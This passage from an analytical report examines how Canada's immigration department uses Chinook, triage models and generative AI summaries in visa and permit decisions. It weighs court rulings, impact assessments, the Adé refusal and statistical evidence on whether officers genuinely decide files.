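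That is a sensible way to stop people from demanding every document a department holds. But it is awkward for anyone who suspects that a tool caused an error, because they have to allege this in their first filing, before they have seen what the tool showed the officer. Some will not know that the officer used Chinook.

### Three kinds of missing record

Having tied relevance to the alleged error, Justice Battista went through the Chinook material item by item.

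The applicants argued that Chinook's working notes were either evidence before the officer or part of her reasons. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court had treated an officer's notes as reasons. The Federal Court found that the Chinook notes were different, because officers make them before deciding, do not use them to justify the result, and replace them with final reasons. At most, the court found, they are evidence of the officer's thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to a review of reasons. The judge added that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every thought an official jotted down.

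This is convincing when the complaint is that the reasons are bad, but much less so when the complaint is that the officer did not make up her own mind, because the parties are then arguing about what she thought. The court also assumed that the notes were the officer's own, although assistants sometimes type summaries into the spreadsheet. A summary written by somebody else is information given to the officer, and losing it is more serious than losing a reminder she wrote to herself. Nobody appears to have shown that an assistant worked on Mehrara's file.

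IRCC has been vague about these notes in public. In February 2022, Jenny Kwan, a member of Parliament, asked whether IRCC deleted them, and Pemi Gill, an IRCC director general, first asked what working notes were. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #7 for Citizenship and Immigration*, Gill then says that officers may write something on the side, but that anything "at all pertinent to the decision" is in GCMS. Officers do not copy the notes column into GCMS at all, so Gill's answer gives no assurance that only trivia is left out.

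**Risk indicators.** Daponte's earlier affidavit had alarmed some lawyers with its account of warnings attached to applications. Best Lawyers' *In "Chinook" immigration system, profiling is encouraged*, published while *Ocran* was still undecided, asked whether IRCC was profiling applicants. Justice Battista accepted that concerns about ITAT were legitimate, and that Chinook could import bias if it generated problematic categories. But the "N/A" in GCMS showed that Mehrara's file carried no indicator, and the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. Justice Battista concluded that the indicators had not affected the decision.

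The "N/A" entry is the better evidence because the system recorded it before anyone had sued. The officer's answer is consistent with it and is not one a witness would invent to look good. Still, it is a little worrying that an officer could refuse applications in Chinook without knowing about one of its main features.

The judge described the spreadsheets as "conglomerative", meaning that they gather working notes, indicators and application data in one place. He found no evidence for the applicants' allegation that the spreadsheets generated their own statistics. If the notes and indicators were irrelevant and the remaining data was in GCMS, the spreadsheet added nothing that the court needed.

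GCMS keeps the information Chinook displays, but it does not preserve the arrangement, which is what Chinook adds. Justice Battista wrote that Chinook, at least in its current form, does not influence officers by reworking or characterizing the evidence. In support, he cited *Raja*, where another judge had described what the tool was intended to do. Neither judgment tested whether a selective display changes what people decide.

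### How Mehrara won

The applicants succeeded without any of this material. The officer had given two reasons for doubting that Mehrara would leave Canada, and the Federal Court found both unjustified.

One was family ties. Mehrara would travel with her son while her husband stayed in Iran, and the officer thought this weakened her ties to home. The judge could not see why taking one close relative and leaving another should make her less likely to return. He also repeated an earlier judge's observation that refusing a study permit because the applicant is bringing a child amounts to refusing everyone who travels with family.

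The other was her study plan, which the officer did not think followed logically from her career. The officer was entitled to be unconvinced by Mehrara's detailed explanation, but had to say why she preferred her own view. The officer also seemed to see a contradiction between being self-employed and studying, but never said what it was. The son's refusal depended on his mother's, so the judge sent both applications to a different officer.

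The judge found that the officer's conclusions contradicted the study plan and that she had not explained why, not that she had failed to read it. The applicants therefore did not need to overcome the presumption that she had considered the plan, or to show that Chinook had distracted her. They had also argued that she secretly disbelieved Mehrara, but the judge saw no sign of that in the notes.

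The way the applicants won made it harder to clarify the law. The government lost the case but won nearly every point about Chinook, and the applicants had little reason to appeal because they had the result they wanted. The judge certified no question for the Federal Court of Appeal. Strictly, he may not have needed to decide the arguments about the tool, since the flaws in the officer's reasons were enough to decide the case. Later judges can still follow what he wrote about it, but they have more room to depart from it than if the result had depended on it.

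### Files with a risk indicator

In paragraph 69, Justice Battista of the Federal Court limited his finding that the record was complete. He based it on the type of error in this case, the officer's reasons and the current evidence about how Chinook works, and warned that the answer might be different in other cases, "particularly in applications where risk indicators are present". He said IRCC's daily deletion of everything the tool generates therefore "may not reflect best practice". He added that the duty to justify public power would mean little if nobody had a basic understanding of how officials exercise it.

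The judge warned IRCC but did not order it to change anything, and did not say what would happen to a refusal if relevant records were missing. In *Examining the Role of Chinook in Immigration Decision-Making*, Otchengco nonetheless reads the passage as an opening for future challenges.

A risk indicator would make a difference because it gives the officer information about a trend among other people, while the other material in Chinook comes from the application or the officer. Justice Battista twice called this kind of information "external". In *Ocran*, Justice Little had quoted the rule that an officer who considers facts extraneous to the application may have to disclose them to the applicant and allow a response. Together, these passages suggest that a flagged applicant could complain both that the record is incomplete and that the process was unfair. No judge seems to have accepted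 that argument yet, and the government would reply that an indicator only shows the officer where to look.

If GCMS showed an indicator for large recent deposits in the file of Salma, the invented pharmacy assistant from Amman, her lawyer would know that a warning existed, because IRCC copies indicators into GCMS. The lawyer could allege in the first filing that the officer had relied on the indicator, which should make it relevant, and then ask for its production under Rule 17. IRCC might resist. It explained in its 2024 briefing that it already withholds specific keywords from access-to-information requests because releasing them could encourage fraud. Even if IRCC handed over the wording, the spreadsheet would be gone. Salma could prove that the officer had received a warning, but not where it appeared on the screen or whether the officer opened her father's letter afterwards. If the reasons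 discussed the deposit sensibly, a judge might well decide that they were sufficient by themselves.

### Who should bear the loss

On Administrative Law Matters, Paul Daly concludes from *Mehrara* that an individual is entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision. He reads the judgment to mean that the department need not explain its tools to the court unless the reasons themselves suggest that an official used one in a way that casts doubt on the decision. He knew of no Canadian case in which the reasons had suggested this. Partly for this reason, he advises critics to use access-to-information requests and seek changes to the statute.

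One objection is that IRCC destroys the records an applicant would need to prove the tool's influence. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* predicts that proving improper delegation will require a complex analysis of how the official used the technology and how far it influenced the finding, but nobody can do that analysis on a spreadsheet that IRCC deleted on the day of the refusal.

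Daly's reading fits the judgment, and for many applicants it does little harm. Someone like Mehrara, whose evidence plainly contradicts the officer's reasons, can win without software records. The objection has more force when the officer gave plausible reasons but had in fact followed a warning or an assistant's summary. That applicant can't point to a mismatch between the evidence and the reasons, and the software records would be almost the only evidence of what went wrong. If a court will look behind the reasons only when something in them arouses suspicion, it will let that refusal stand.

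Daly's alternatives only partly help such a person. Access requests can produce general documents, such as manuals and policies, and researchers have learned a good deal from them. But they cannot recover a deleted spreadsheet, and IRCC withholds the keywords. Legislation could do more, for instance by requiring IRCC to keep each applicant's row of the spreadsheet until the deadline for a court challenge has passed, but this would not help people whose records are already gone.

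The general law on destroyed evidence doesn't help much either. In ordinary lawsuits, Canadian judges can presume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it, but usually only if that party acted deliberately when litigation was under way or expected. IRCC routinely deletes every officer's spreadsheets, for approvals and refusals alike, and gives privacy as the reason, so it would be hard to show that it was trying to hide anything about one student from Iran. The argument has been somewhat stronger since October 2024, when a judge told the department that these records may matter in some cases. IRCC could now find it harder to defend deleting them from a flagged file than it did in Mehrara's case.

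### Since Mehrara

No applicant in a reported case appears to have taken up the invitation. The applicants in *Espinosa Cotacachi* and *Pjetracaj*, decided within a few months of *Mehrara*, relied on general complaints about Chinook and failed. Karas and Asadi surveyed the case law in July 2026. The latest Chinook ruling they discussed was *Mehrara*, and they mentioned no challenge to a flagged file or order to produce the tool's records. Such a case may exist among the many visa rulings that attract no commentary, or the government may have settled one before a hearing.

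IRCC does not seem to have announced a change to daily deletion either. It has been planning to replace the software for years. In 2021, Balakrishnan found a contract of roughly $1.8 million with the consulting firm Accenture to build a substitute for Chinook. IRCC told the Commons immigration committee in February 2024 that it was moving the tool from Excel to the cloud and expected to finish in 2023, a date that had already passed. A cloud system could log which documents an officer opened, and for how long, without saving a spreadsheet of other people's data. But in the same briefing, IRCC said Chinook protects privacy by storing no client information, so the department may design the new version not to keep records either.

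## Government assurances that an officer reviewed the file

When the software records are gone and the officer has not testified, IRCC answers doubts about officers' judgment mostly with general statements. It tells Parliament, reporters and applicants that officers make every refusal, that it trains them not to defer to software and, more recently, that an officer has verified any text written by a language model. Some of these statements appear in documents that federal rules require IRCC to publish, which gives them more weight than statements to the press, but they are still the department's account of its own staff.

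### The Directive and its impact levels

The main rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to most federal departments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes tools used when an officer makes the final decision, so IRCC can't avoid the Directive by saying that an officer made the decision.

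Before a department starts using such a tool, the senior official in charge of the program must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a scored questionnaire that places the tool at one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Adopting them does not lower the level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

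The department that wants the tool answers the questions about it. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else knows the tool well enough, but it makes outside checks important. Peer review begins at Level II, where one qualified expert is enough, and that expert may work for another government institution.

IRCC placed both its visitor visa triage and its in-Canada work permit tools at Level II. As the Directive stood in 2024, a department could let a Level II system decide without direct human involvement. Only Levels III and IV required a human to make the final decision. To its credit, IRCC went further than the Directive by promising that officers make every refusal. But because the Directive did not require this, nobody enforcing it would have had to check whether IRCC kept the promise.

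The training requirements were similar. Level II required the department only to provide documentation on how the system worked. Level III required staff to complete courses, and Level IV also required the department to have a way to verify that they had done so.

On paper, Level II required a department to give refused applicants a meaningful explanation covering the system's role, the criteria it applied, the output it produced and the main factors in the decision. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, says that applicants rarely learn how their file moved through the system, and that the records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. IRCC could reply that there is nothing to explain because the model plays no part in a refusal, but this is true only if triage has no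 influence on officers.

A department that breaks the Directive answers to the Treasury Board, not to the applicant. The Canadian Bar Association has complained to IRCC that Canada has no enforceable legislation on AI and that Parliament has not amended the immigration statute to govern its use. The 2015 amendment permits automated decisions but does not regulate them.

### What IRCC declares about its officers

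In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the work permit tools, IRCC states that officers "are trained to not let the triage results influence their decisions". It also says the user manual describes the triage bins as administrative groupings with no bearing on an applicant's risk. Officers receive a spreadsheet showing each application's triage result alongside key information from the file, but IRCC says they "do not limit their review to the contents of the spreadsheet".

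That last statement probably describes a plan, though it is worded as an observation. Departments must complete the assessment before a tool goes into use, and IRCC listed this project as being in its implementation phase. Officers may well have worked as IRCC intended, but the assessment is not evidence that they did.

IRCC also says it continually checks whether officers reach the same positive results as the tools. Like the blind check on the visitor visa model, this tests the software's approvals, not whether officers read a file from the complex bin more suspiciously than they would read the same file without a label.

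The low impact score depends partly on an untested claim about officer training. IRCC acknowledged that the stakes of these decisions are very high, that the area attracts intense scrutiny or frequent litigation, and that the tools make assessments requiring judgment or discretion. It then rated the likely impact on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", mainly because the tools can only approve applications. This rating is reasonable if sorting has no effect on the applications the tools don't approve, and IRCC cites the training as its safeguard against such an effect. The low score also reduces IRCC's training obligations.

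For visitor visas, IRCC relies more on withholding information from officers. Its assessment states that officers will not know the triage rules or receive information about the system's analysis. This is a better safeguard than telling officers to ignore something they can see, although they can still notice that a file arrived without automatic approval.

### Checking the claims from outside

Outsiders can check most of the paperwork, including which assessments IRCC has published, when it published them and what level it chose. They can also find gaps. In its February 2026 briefing for the minister, IRCC claimed to conduct assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use AI. Yet in June 2026, eight years after officers began using Chinook, IRCC listed its assessment as "in progress". IRCC may consider Chinook exempt because it applies no rules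 and recommends nothing, but it condenses files for officers, so it seems to fit the Directive's definition of a tool that assists their judgment.

The claim that officers make every refusal is probably true. None of the applicants in the main Chinook cases showed that software had issued a refusal by itself. But the claim covers only refusals, and software can give final approval to some electronic travel authorizations and, under a temporary program, to some Ukrainians seeking emergency travel. Because the triage rules are secret, nobody outside the government can confirm that they never produce a refusal.

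The peer review of the visa triage system adds little on this point. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for the system says that the National Research Council, a federal research agency, wrote the review in 2018, before the Directive existed, and that the review does not cover everything the Directive requires. The reviewers cannot have examined the third visa model, which IRCC introduced in 2022. They mostly assessed how IRCC had built the software rather than how officers used it.

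Nobody outside IRCC can directly check whether officers read the whole file or ignore the triage result. A training manual would show what IRCC told officers, but not what they remembered or did. The officer in *Mehrara* did not know about Chinook's risk indicators, which gives little reason for confidence in the training. IRCC does not seem to have published any test of whether the training works.

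Officers' notes are the most useful check an applicant has, because they can reveal a mistake. IRCC now sends them with many refusals but may leave out parts for security, privacy or "other concerns", according to Daily Hive's *Canada's immigration refusal letters will now explain why you're denied*.

### What applicants make of the system

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's official account of visitor visa triage with what applicants say to each other. The four University of Toronto researchers first read the impact assessment and the National Research Council review, and used an existing framework for public-sector algorithms to code each passage under bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. Much of the evidence IRCC mentions, such as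 its bias testing and its logs of officers overriding the system, is not public.

In September 2025, the researchers then collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Only three clusters, about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers read these closely. The main qualitative findings therefore come from roughly 160 posts.

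The title comes from one of them. A traveller's friend applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada and reported having $1,500 for the stay. IRCC refused him for insufficient finances, and the traveller asked, "Is this not enough?" Others wondered how much money to show, whether a US visa would help, or whether a family should apply together. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would hurt their later chances.

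Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between IRCC and applicants. IRCC's experts can interpret the model, but applicants can't and instead infer the criteria from other people's results. IRCC presents the process as uniform, but applicants believe that nationality and place of application affect it. IRCC also rates the system's effects as moderate and reversible, while applicants arrange jobs, weddings and births around the wait. The researchers propose adding this cross-border dimension to the framework.

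The first finding is the most relevant to official assurances. IRCC may be right that its decision tree is easy to explain, but it explains the tree to auditors and withholds the rules from applicants. An applicant who reads the whole assessment can't tell what an officer did with their bank statement.

The study does not show that triage caused any of these refusals or delays, or that officers failed to use their judgment. The people posting didn't know how software had sorted their files. Applicants guessed at the right bank balance long before 2018, and would presumably continue to if IRCC stopped using the models. Das and colleagues treat the posts as personal accounts, not as representative opinion, and they could not retrieve deleted posts, which may have included some of the most sensitive cases. They also compare IRCC's rating of the triage tool with applicants' experience of the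 whole visa process, in which a refusal can be devastating even if the sorting software had little to do with it.

IRCC told New Canadian Media that it trains officers to assess applications "fairly and consistently" whatever the applicant's country, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The researchers had compared this sort of assurance with the posts. Ansari pointed out that applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage classification itself.

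### The refusal of Kémy Adé

One case provided a rare chance to compare an assurance with the facts of a file. Kémy Adé, a health scientist from France with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a post-doctoral fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. In late February 2026, about a year after she applied for permanent residence, IRCC refused her application, saying that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed.

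In *When AI gets it wrong*, a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column, Powell (2026) recounts that Adé had never done, or claimed to have done, any of the duties in the letter, which included wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting.

At the bottom of the refusal letter, IRCC disclosed that it had used generative AI to help process the application. It added that an officer had verified all generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision, according to the Toronto Star's summary, quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a reader's post on Slashdot by haroldbasset. The Star, which broke the story in March, believed this was the first time IRCC had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

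Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The department said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets Adé's nationality wrong. That doesn't explain the robot panels. News outlets do not appear to have reported what IRCC decided after reopening the file.

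Vukelic inferred that the software had "hallucinated" the job description, meaning it had produced plausible but false text. Several headlines then presented this as fact. His guess is reasonable, since language models do make such errors and IRCC had just disclosed using one. But nobody has published the generated text or the officer's notes, and Vukelic himself said he would love to see what the officer saw. The duties sound like those of a real electrical worker, so an officer might have pasted them from another applicant's file, or the software might have accurately summarized a misfiled document.

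It is easier to establish that the duties were not properly checked than to establish where the error came from. The duties were the reason for the refusal, and Adé's description of her work was in the application. An officer who had compared the two should have noticed that building robot panels did not match her work as an immunologist. If the software produced the duties, the statement that an officer had verified all generated content was either false or described a check too superficial to be worth much. If a person introduced them, the statement could be literally true and still mislead her into thinking that someone had checked the basis of her refusal.

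One case can't show how often this happens. Officers were making serious mistakes about applicants' evidence well before generative AI, and an error as absurd as this one is unusually easy to catch. If a model slightly understated someone's supervisory duties, reporters might never notice.

### Processing and deciding

IRCC's public statements about generative AI are hard to reconcile. In November 2024 it told Parliament, in an answer on openparliament.ca, that it used no "external" generative AI tools in support of decisions on applications. In the February 2026 briefing, it made the broader claim that it did not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in support of those decisions, but it also listed "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it was using. IRCC had just given staff an internal chatbot for writing, summarizing and analysis, but nobody has established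 which tool someone used on Adé's file.

IRCC's first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released that same month, helps explain how the department might reconcile these statements. The strategy classes triaging applications and creating summaries as low-risk, everyday administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". It places assessments and recommended options in a separate, medium-risk category, and rules out tools that refuse applications or recommend refusal. It also mentions internal guidelines for using generative AI in application processing.

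In many files this distinction makes little sense. Whether Adé qualified depended on what work she had done, so summarizing her duties wrongly nearly amounted to refusing her. A summary has less influence if the officer also reads the original, but it then saves less time.

The strategy contains commitments that would help if IRCC carried them out. IRCC promises to keep a human in the loop, to identify AI-generated output as coming from a specific system, and to validate all AI-generated information used in its administrative processes "rigorously" against reliable sources. It does not specify how an officer should validate the information or what record should be kept. Adé's refusal arrived within weeks, perhaps days, of the promise. IRCC could fairly say that a new strategy takes time to work, but the disclaimer in her letter described verification as already done.

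Some of the pressure for more specific answers comes from the AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally (AIMICI), a nonprofit that immigration lawyers launched in October 2025. Its co-founders include William Tao and Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, the expert witness and the lawyer in *Mehrara*, and Karina Juma and Andrew Koltun. Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, traces the group to 2021, when Tao contacted Moayyed after learning of Daponte's affidavit about Chinook. Its members file access requests, and it has produced reports for courts and the Treasury Board Secretariat. The group hopes to have people ready to join a court case that raises these issues.

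IRCC told Tao and Moayyed that the group's feedback had been crucial to the strategy. Juma calls the strategy a good start, but objects that it describes the tools without addressing "how much sway" they have over the officer. AIMICI is not neutral, since its founders represent refused applicants, and it has no power to inspect IRCC's systems. Still, Juma identifies the main omission. IRCC keeps repeating that its tools don't refuse anyone, which few informed critics dispute, but it says much less about how the tools affect the officers who decide.

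### The weight of a verification statement

When a disclaimer like the one in Adé's letter admits that IRCC used generative AI, that is good evidence that it did, because the department gains little by inventing the admission. The disclaimer is weak evidence that an officer verified the output if IRCC adds the same words to every such letter, since they would appear whether the officer spent twenty minutes comparing documents or none.

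Suppose IRCC sent such a letter to Salma, the invented pharmacy assistant whose father sold a van to pay for her course. If the refusal gave the wrong price for the van, she could use the contract to prove the mistake despite the disclaimer. If the price was right, she could not tell from the disclaimer whether the officer had opened the contract or the software had copied the price from it.

The admission could be the more valuable part for an applicant because they would know what to ask for, though it would not win a case by itself. In *Haghshenas* the judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but upheld the refusal because an officer had made the decision and it was reasonable. Mehrara's lawyer raised her complaints about software records too late for them to be central to the case. An applicant with a letter disclosing the use of generative AI could allege in the first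 court filing that the AI had introduced a specific error, then ask for the generated text and any record of the officer's check. A judge might still find this material irrelevant if the error was plain from the reasons.

IRCC's disclaimer, as the Star reported it, referred only to "an officer". Canada's refugee tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), expects more detail from the people who appear before it. Its *Practice notice* on AI requires a party who uses AI to generate or materially change content in a document to declare this and name the person who reviewed and verified it. Naming the reviewer doesn't prove that they did the work, but it gives them a reason to be careful and lets others question them.

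No court appears to have ruled on a statement that an officer verified AI-generated content. Law360 Canada reports that judges are becoming stricter with lawyers who file AI output without checking it. For officers, the closest guide is probably the *Cepeda-Gutierrez* rule on general claims to have considered the evidence. A judge applying that rule would presumably accept the disclaimer if the reasons were accurate and disregard it if they were plainly wrong, as in Adé's letter. Because IRCC reopened her file, a judge is unlikely to consider that refusal.

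## Time stamps, workloads and refusal rates as evidence

IRCC's assurances are hard to check against a single file, so applicants and their lawyers have also looked for indirect signs that officers are not really deciding. They point to when an officer saved a decision, how long officers spend on each application and how many applications they refuse. Canadian judges have given such evidence little weight when an applicant challenges a single refusal. In 2020 a judge in New York gave statistics a great deal of weight, but the plaintiffs in that case were challenging a policy.

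### Matching time stamps

Ana Karen Juárez López, a 30-year-old from Mexico, had degrees in special education and international trade and worked in logistics. She applied for a study permit to take a two-year diploma in personal fitness training at Mount Royal University. An officer refused the application, finding that the plan did not fit her background or lead to a clear career. The officer's reasons and the statement that the officer had used Chinook had the same time stamp in GCMS.

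Justice Grammond, who had earlier decided *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, upheld the refusal in November 2025. In his *Judgment and Reasons* (2025), he acknowledged the matching times but held that they did not show "what amount of time the officer devoted to the review". He found the evidence too weak to rebut the presumption of consideration. It also did not show that Chinook had unduly influenced the officer, or suggest that the officer "did not really make the decision".

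He was right about the time stamp. It records when an entry reached the system. Chinook exports its entries to GCMS after the officer has decided, so one would expect them to arrive together. The times would match whether the officer had read for an hour or for thirty seconds.

A run of time stamps could mislead in the same way. If an officer's refusals reached GCMS a few seconds apart, the officer might have rushed through them, or might have reviewed forty files over a morning and then exported them together.

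To answer the question, a judge would need a log of when the deciding officer opened and closed each document and when the officer chose to refuse. Chinook does not keep such a log. If there were one for Salma, the invented pharmacy assistant, and it showed that nobody had opened her father's letter before the refusal, that would be strong evidence of neglect. A log showing that the letter was open for six minutes would help the government less, because the officer could have been on the phone.

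Juárez López might have lost even with a perfect log. Her letter had only two paragraphs on the benefits of the course, including a plan to open a fitness centre with her father, and Grammond found them extremely vague. Her lawyer mentioned a detailed business plan, but it was not in the record. Still, the officer did not mention the fitness centre in the notes, which could have applied to almost anyone with a degree who wanted to change careers.

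### Minutes per application

The most specific figure for officers' workload is an average of 11 minutes per application, which seems to come from a single conference slide. The slide, in *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes* (Zyfi, 2023), lists some of the offices that used Chinook, with an unexplained number beside each, and adds "Average 11 minutes!" It has no method, period or definition for the average, and "per application" is only the most likely meaning. The figure could be the time the officer spent reading, the time everyone spent on the file, or only the time spent in Chinook.

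Other figures on review times are no better supported. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, Mehrara's lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend under two minutes reviewing each temporary resident application, but the article does not reproduce those figures. In March 2012, six years before Chinook, a member of Parliament said a former officer had heard from colleagues that they spent five minutes on an average visitor visa, according to openparliament.ca.

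These figures probably measure different things and shouldn't be read as a trend. An average for all temporary resident applications, for example, could include routine visitor visas for which a model had already approved eligibility. A trend would mean that officers doubled their reading time after getting a tool designed to reduce it, then cut it by more than 80%. The 2012 figure does suggest that officers were making quick decisions before the software was introduced.

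Even a reliable average would not show how long an officer spent on one file. Suppose an officer in Salma's visa office decides 40 applications in 440 minutes, an average of 11 minutes each. The officer might spend 4 minutes on each of 30 routine files and 32 minutes on each of 10 difficult ones, including Salma's, or one minute on Salma's file and a little over 11 minutes on each of the other 39. Salma has a good complaint only in the second case, but the average is the same in both.

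An average can still be evidence about the office as a whole. If officers spend an average of two minutes per file, 100 files take 200 minutes, and at most 10 of those files can have received 20 minutes or more. So if a proper reading of a study permit application takes 20 minutes, a verified two-minute average for these applications would prove that at least 90% of them did not get one. It would not prove that Salma's was among them, especially as officers presumably spend longer on files with awkward bank deposits.

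Figures that covered only refused study permits at one office, and showed the full spread of times, would be much more useful than an overall average. Without them, lawyers have to estimate, and the judge in *Mehrara* rejected one such estimate because it rested on untested assumptions.

### Refusal rates before Parliament

Refusal rates at least come from official data. In January 2022, a member of Parliament asked the government in writing why study permit refusals had "increased significantly" since Chinook was introduced in March 2018 (openparliament.ca, 2022). Abigail Ocran's lawyer had also linked the increase to Chinook in her court case. In *Immigration minister defends use of Chinook processing tool*, Hemmadi (2022) reported that the minister, Sean Fraser, had seen data suggesting that applicants got "a fair opportunity to make their case". This defence of the tool did not explain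 the increase.

Refusal rates did rise between 2016 and 2020. *Differential Treatment in Recruitment and Acceptance Rates of Foreign Students in Quebec*, a 2022 report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration, gives rates of 31% in 2016, 34% in 2017, 40% in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 40% in 2021. For 2018, Balakrishnan found a rate of 34% in the *Ocran* court documents, which give 33% rather than 34% for 2017.

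Changes in the refusal rate match the use of Chinook only loosely. The rate hardly rose in the year IRCC introduced the tool, perhaps because only a few offices had it at first. It then rose by 15 percentage points in two years, which would be consistent with the tool spreading. But it fell by 9 points in 2021, when officers were still using Chinook. The pandemic may account for some of the 2020 peak.

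In 2018, IRCC also opened the Student Direct Stream, a faster route with stricter financial and language requirements, to applicants from Vietnam and three other countries. Martin Basiri, who runs a student recruitment company, told the committee that the approval rate for Vietnamese students then fell from 90% to about 40% because of the language requirement. A before-and-after comparison for Vietnam would therefore seem to show that Chinook sharply increased refusals, even if it had no effect on them.

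The mix of applicants also affects the refusal rate. In 2021 officers refused 69% of applications from African countries and 35% of the rest. At those rates, if the African share of applications rose from 10% to 20%, the overall refusal rate would rise from about 38% to 42% even if no officer became stricter. Refusal rates can vary as much by level of study as by country. In 2020 officers refused 55% of Moroccans applying to Quebec's pre-university and technical colleges, but only 7% of those applying for doctorates.

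The rules and the mix of applicants don't show that officers treated people fairly. The committee also heard about racism within IRCC. In focus groups with 54 employees, some reported that colleagues called certain African countries "the dirty 30", and some thought bias must affect decisions. The participants were volunteers, so their accounts can't establish how common racism was or how many refusals it caused. Refusal rates in Africa were already high before Chinook and rose by only about one point between 2016–2018 and 2019–2021, while those in the Middle East rose from 36.6% to 58.8%.

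Comparing offices that used Chinook with those that did not wouldn't settle the question, because managers did not adopt it at random. According to a witness quoted on openparliament.ca, the manager of the visa program in the United States considered the tool but found it unsuitable because applications there varied too much and needed individual review. Officers refused only 13% of American study permit applicants in 2021, but it would be unreasonable to attribute that rate to not using Chinook.

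Chinook reached some offices before others. A better study would test whether refusals rose at each office when it adopted the tool, compared with refusals of similar applicants at offices that did not yet have it. No one seems to have published such a study. IRCC cannot separate the applications processed with Chinook from the rest, but the date each office adopted it might be enough for this comparison.

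If that study found an effect, it would show that the tool changed outcomes, but not that officers had stopped deciding. Officers might read every file and refuse more of them because stock wording makes refusals easier to write. Or they might give the files little thought and approve more of them.

The committee recommended automatic third-party audits of offices with high refusal rates. This seems sensible, because an auditor could open the files and find out why the rate was high. IRCC's own monitoring has been patchy. In December 2023, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2023) heard from auditors that the department had not done enough to check whether an automated eligibility tool for permanent residence gave different results for different groups.

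### The Federal Court's caseload

Some lawyers see the number of people challenging decisions as another sign that the decisions are poor. The growth is easy to misread because the two main news reports use different counts. The Canadian Press (2026) counted only immigration cases, while Global News' *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court* (2026) gave totals for all of the court's proceedings.

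| Period | Immigration cases | All proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 6,400 | About 7,600 |
| 2021 | 9,700 | No figure |
| 2025 | More than 28,000 | About 33,000 (estimate) |
| January to March 2026 | More than 6,600 | No figure |
| January to September 2026 | No figure | Nearly 31,000 |

The 2025 estimate assumes that immigration made up 86% of the court's cases, as The Canadian Press reported. Immigration cases more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The 2020 figure of 6,400 was in line with the previous decade, so the pandemic does not explain the low starting point. All proceedings also roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only nine months. The figures of 28,000 and 31,000 are not successive points in one series. Filings came in slightly more slowly in the first quarter of 2026 than on average in 2025, so either they accelerated sharply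 after March or the two reports differ in some other way.

Jacqueline Bonisteel, an immigration lawyer in Ottawa, attributes part of the surge to automation, which she says leads officers to spend less time on each file and send out "canned lines". An officer refused a client of Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, because of the client's family ties in Canada, although her children were in the Philippines. Reddy said such mistakes used to be unusual but are now common.

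The government denies the connection. Taous Ait, the immigration minister's press secretary, repeated the usual assurance about human review and said that no single factor explains the litigation. She cited record numbers of decisions and more applications than Canada has places for. Bonisteel agreed that demand and tighter immigration levels could partly explain the litigation.

The lawyers see many more refusals than the public does, and their examples resemble the errors that judges found in *Shaikh* and *Taghizadeh*. But the number of court cases is weak evidence of what caused those errors. IRCC had been using Chinook and its first triage models for about two years by 2020, when that number was still normal. If officers refuse four times as many people, there should be roughly four times as many court cases, however carefully the officers read.

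The number of challenges per thousand refusals would be more informative, along with the share that applicants win or the government settles. Even then, some applicants would be counted more than once. Andrew Koltun, a lawyer in St. Catharines, told The Canadian Press that an Afghan client won in court, received a second refusal that copied the first, and had to sue again. His account raises concern about one officer's independence, but it also means that one person accounts for two court challenges.

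### Detention decisions in New York

Statistics were much more persuasive in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a case against U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer can often choose whether to detain or release them while the case continues. To be released, the person must satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings. Since 2013, officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which scores these risks and recommends what to do.

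The program could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention, or leaving the choice to a supervisor. In February 2020, Jose Velesaca, a detainee from Ecuador, sued on behalf of people held by ICE's New York office, alleging that the office had adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. According to the complaint, ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, leaving detention as the only outcome the program could recommend.

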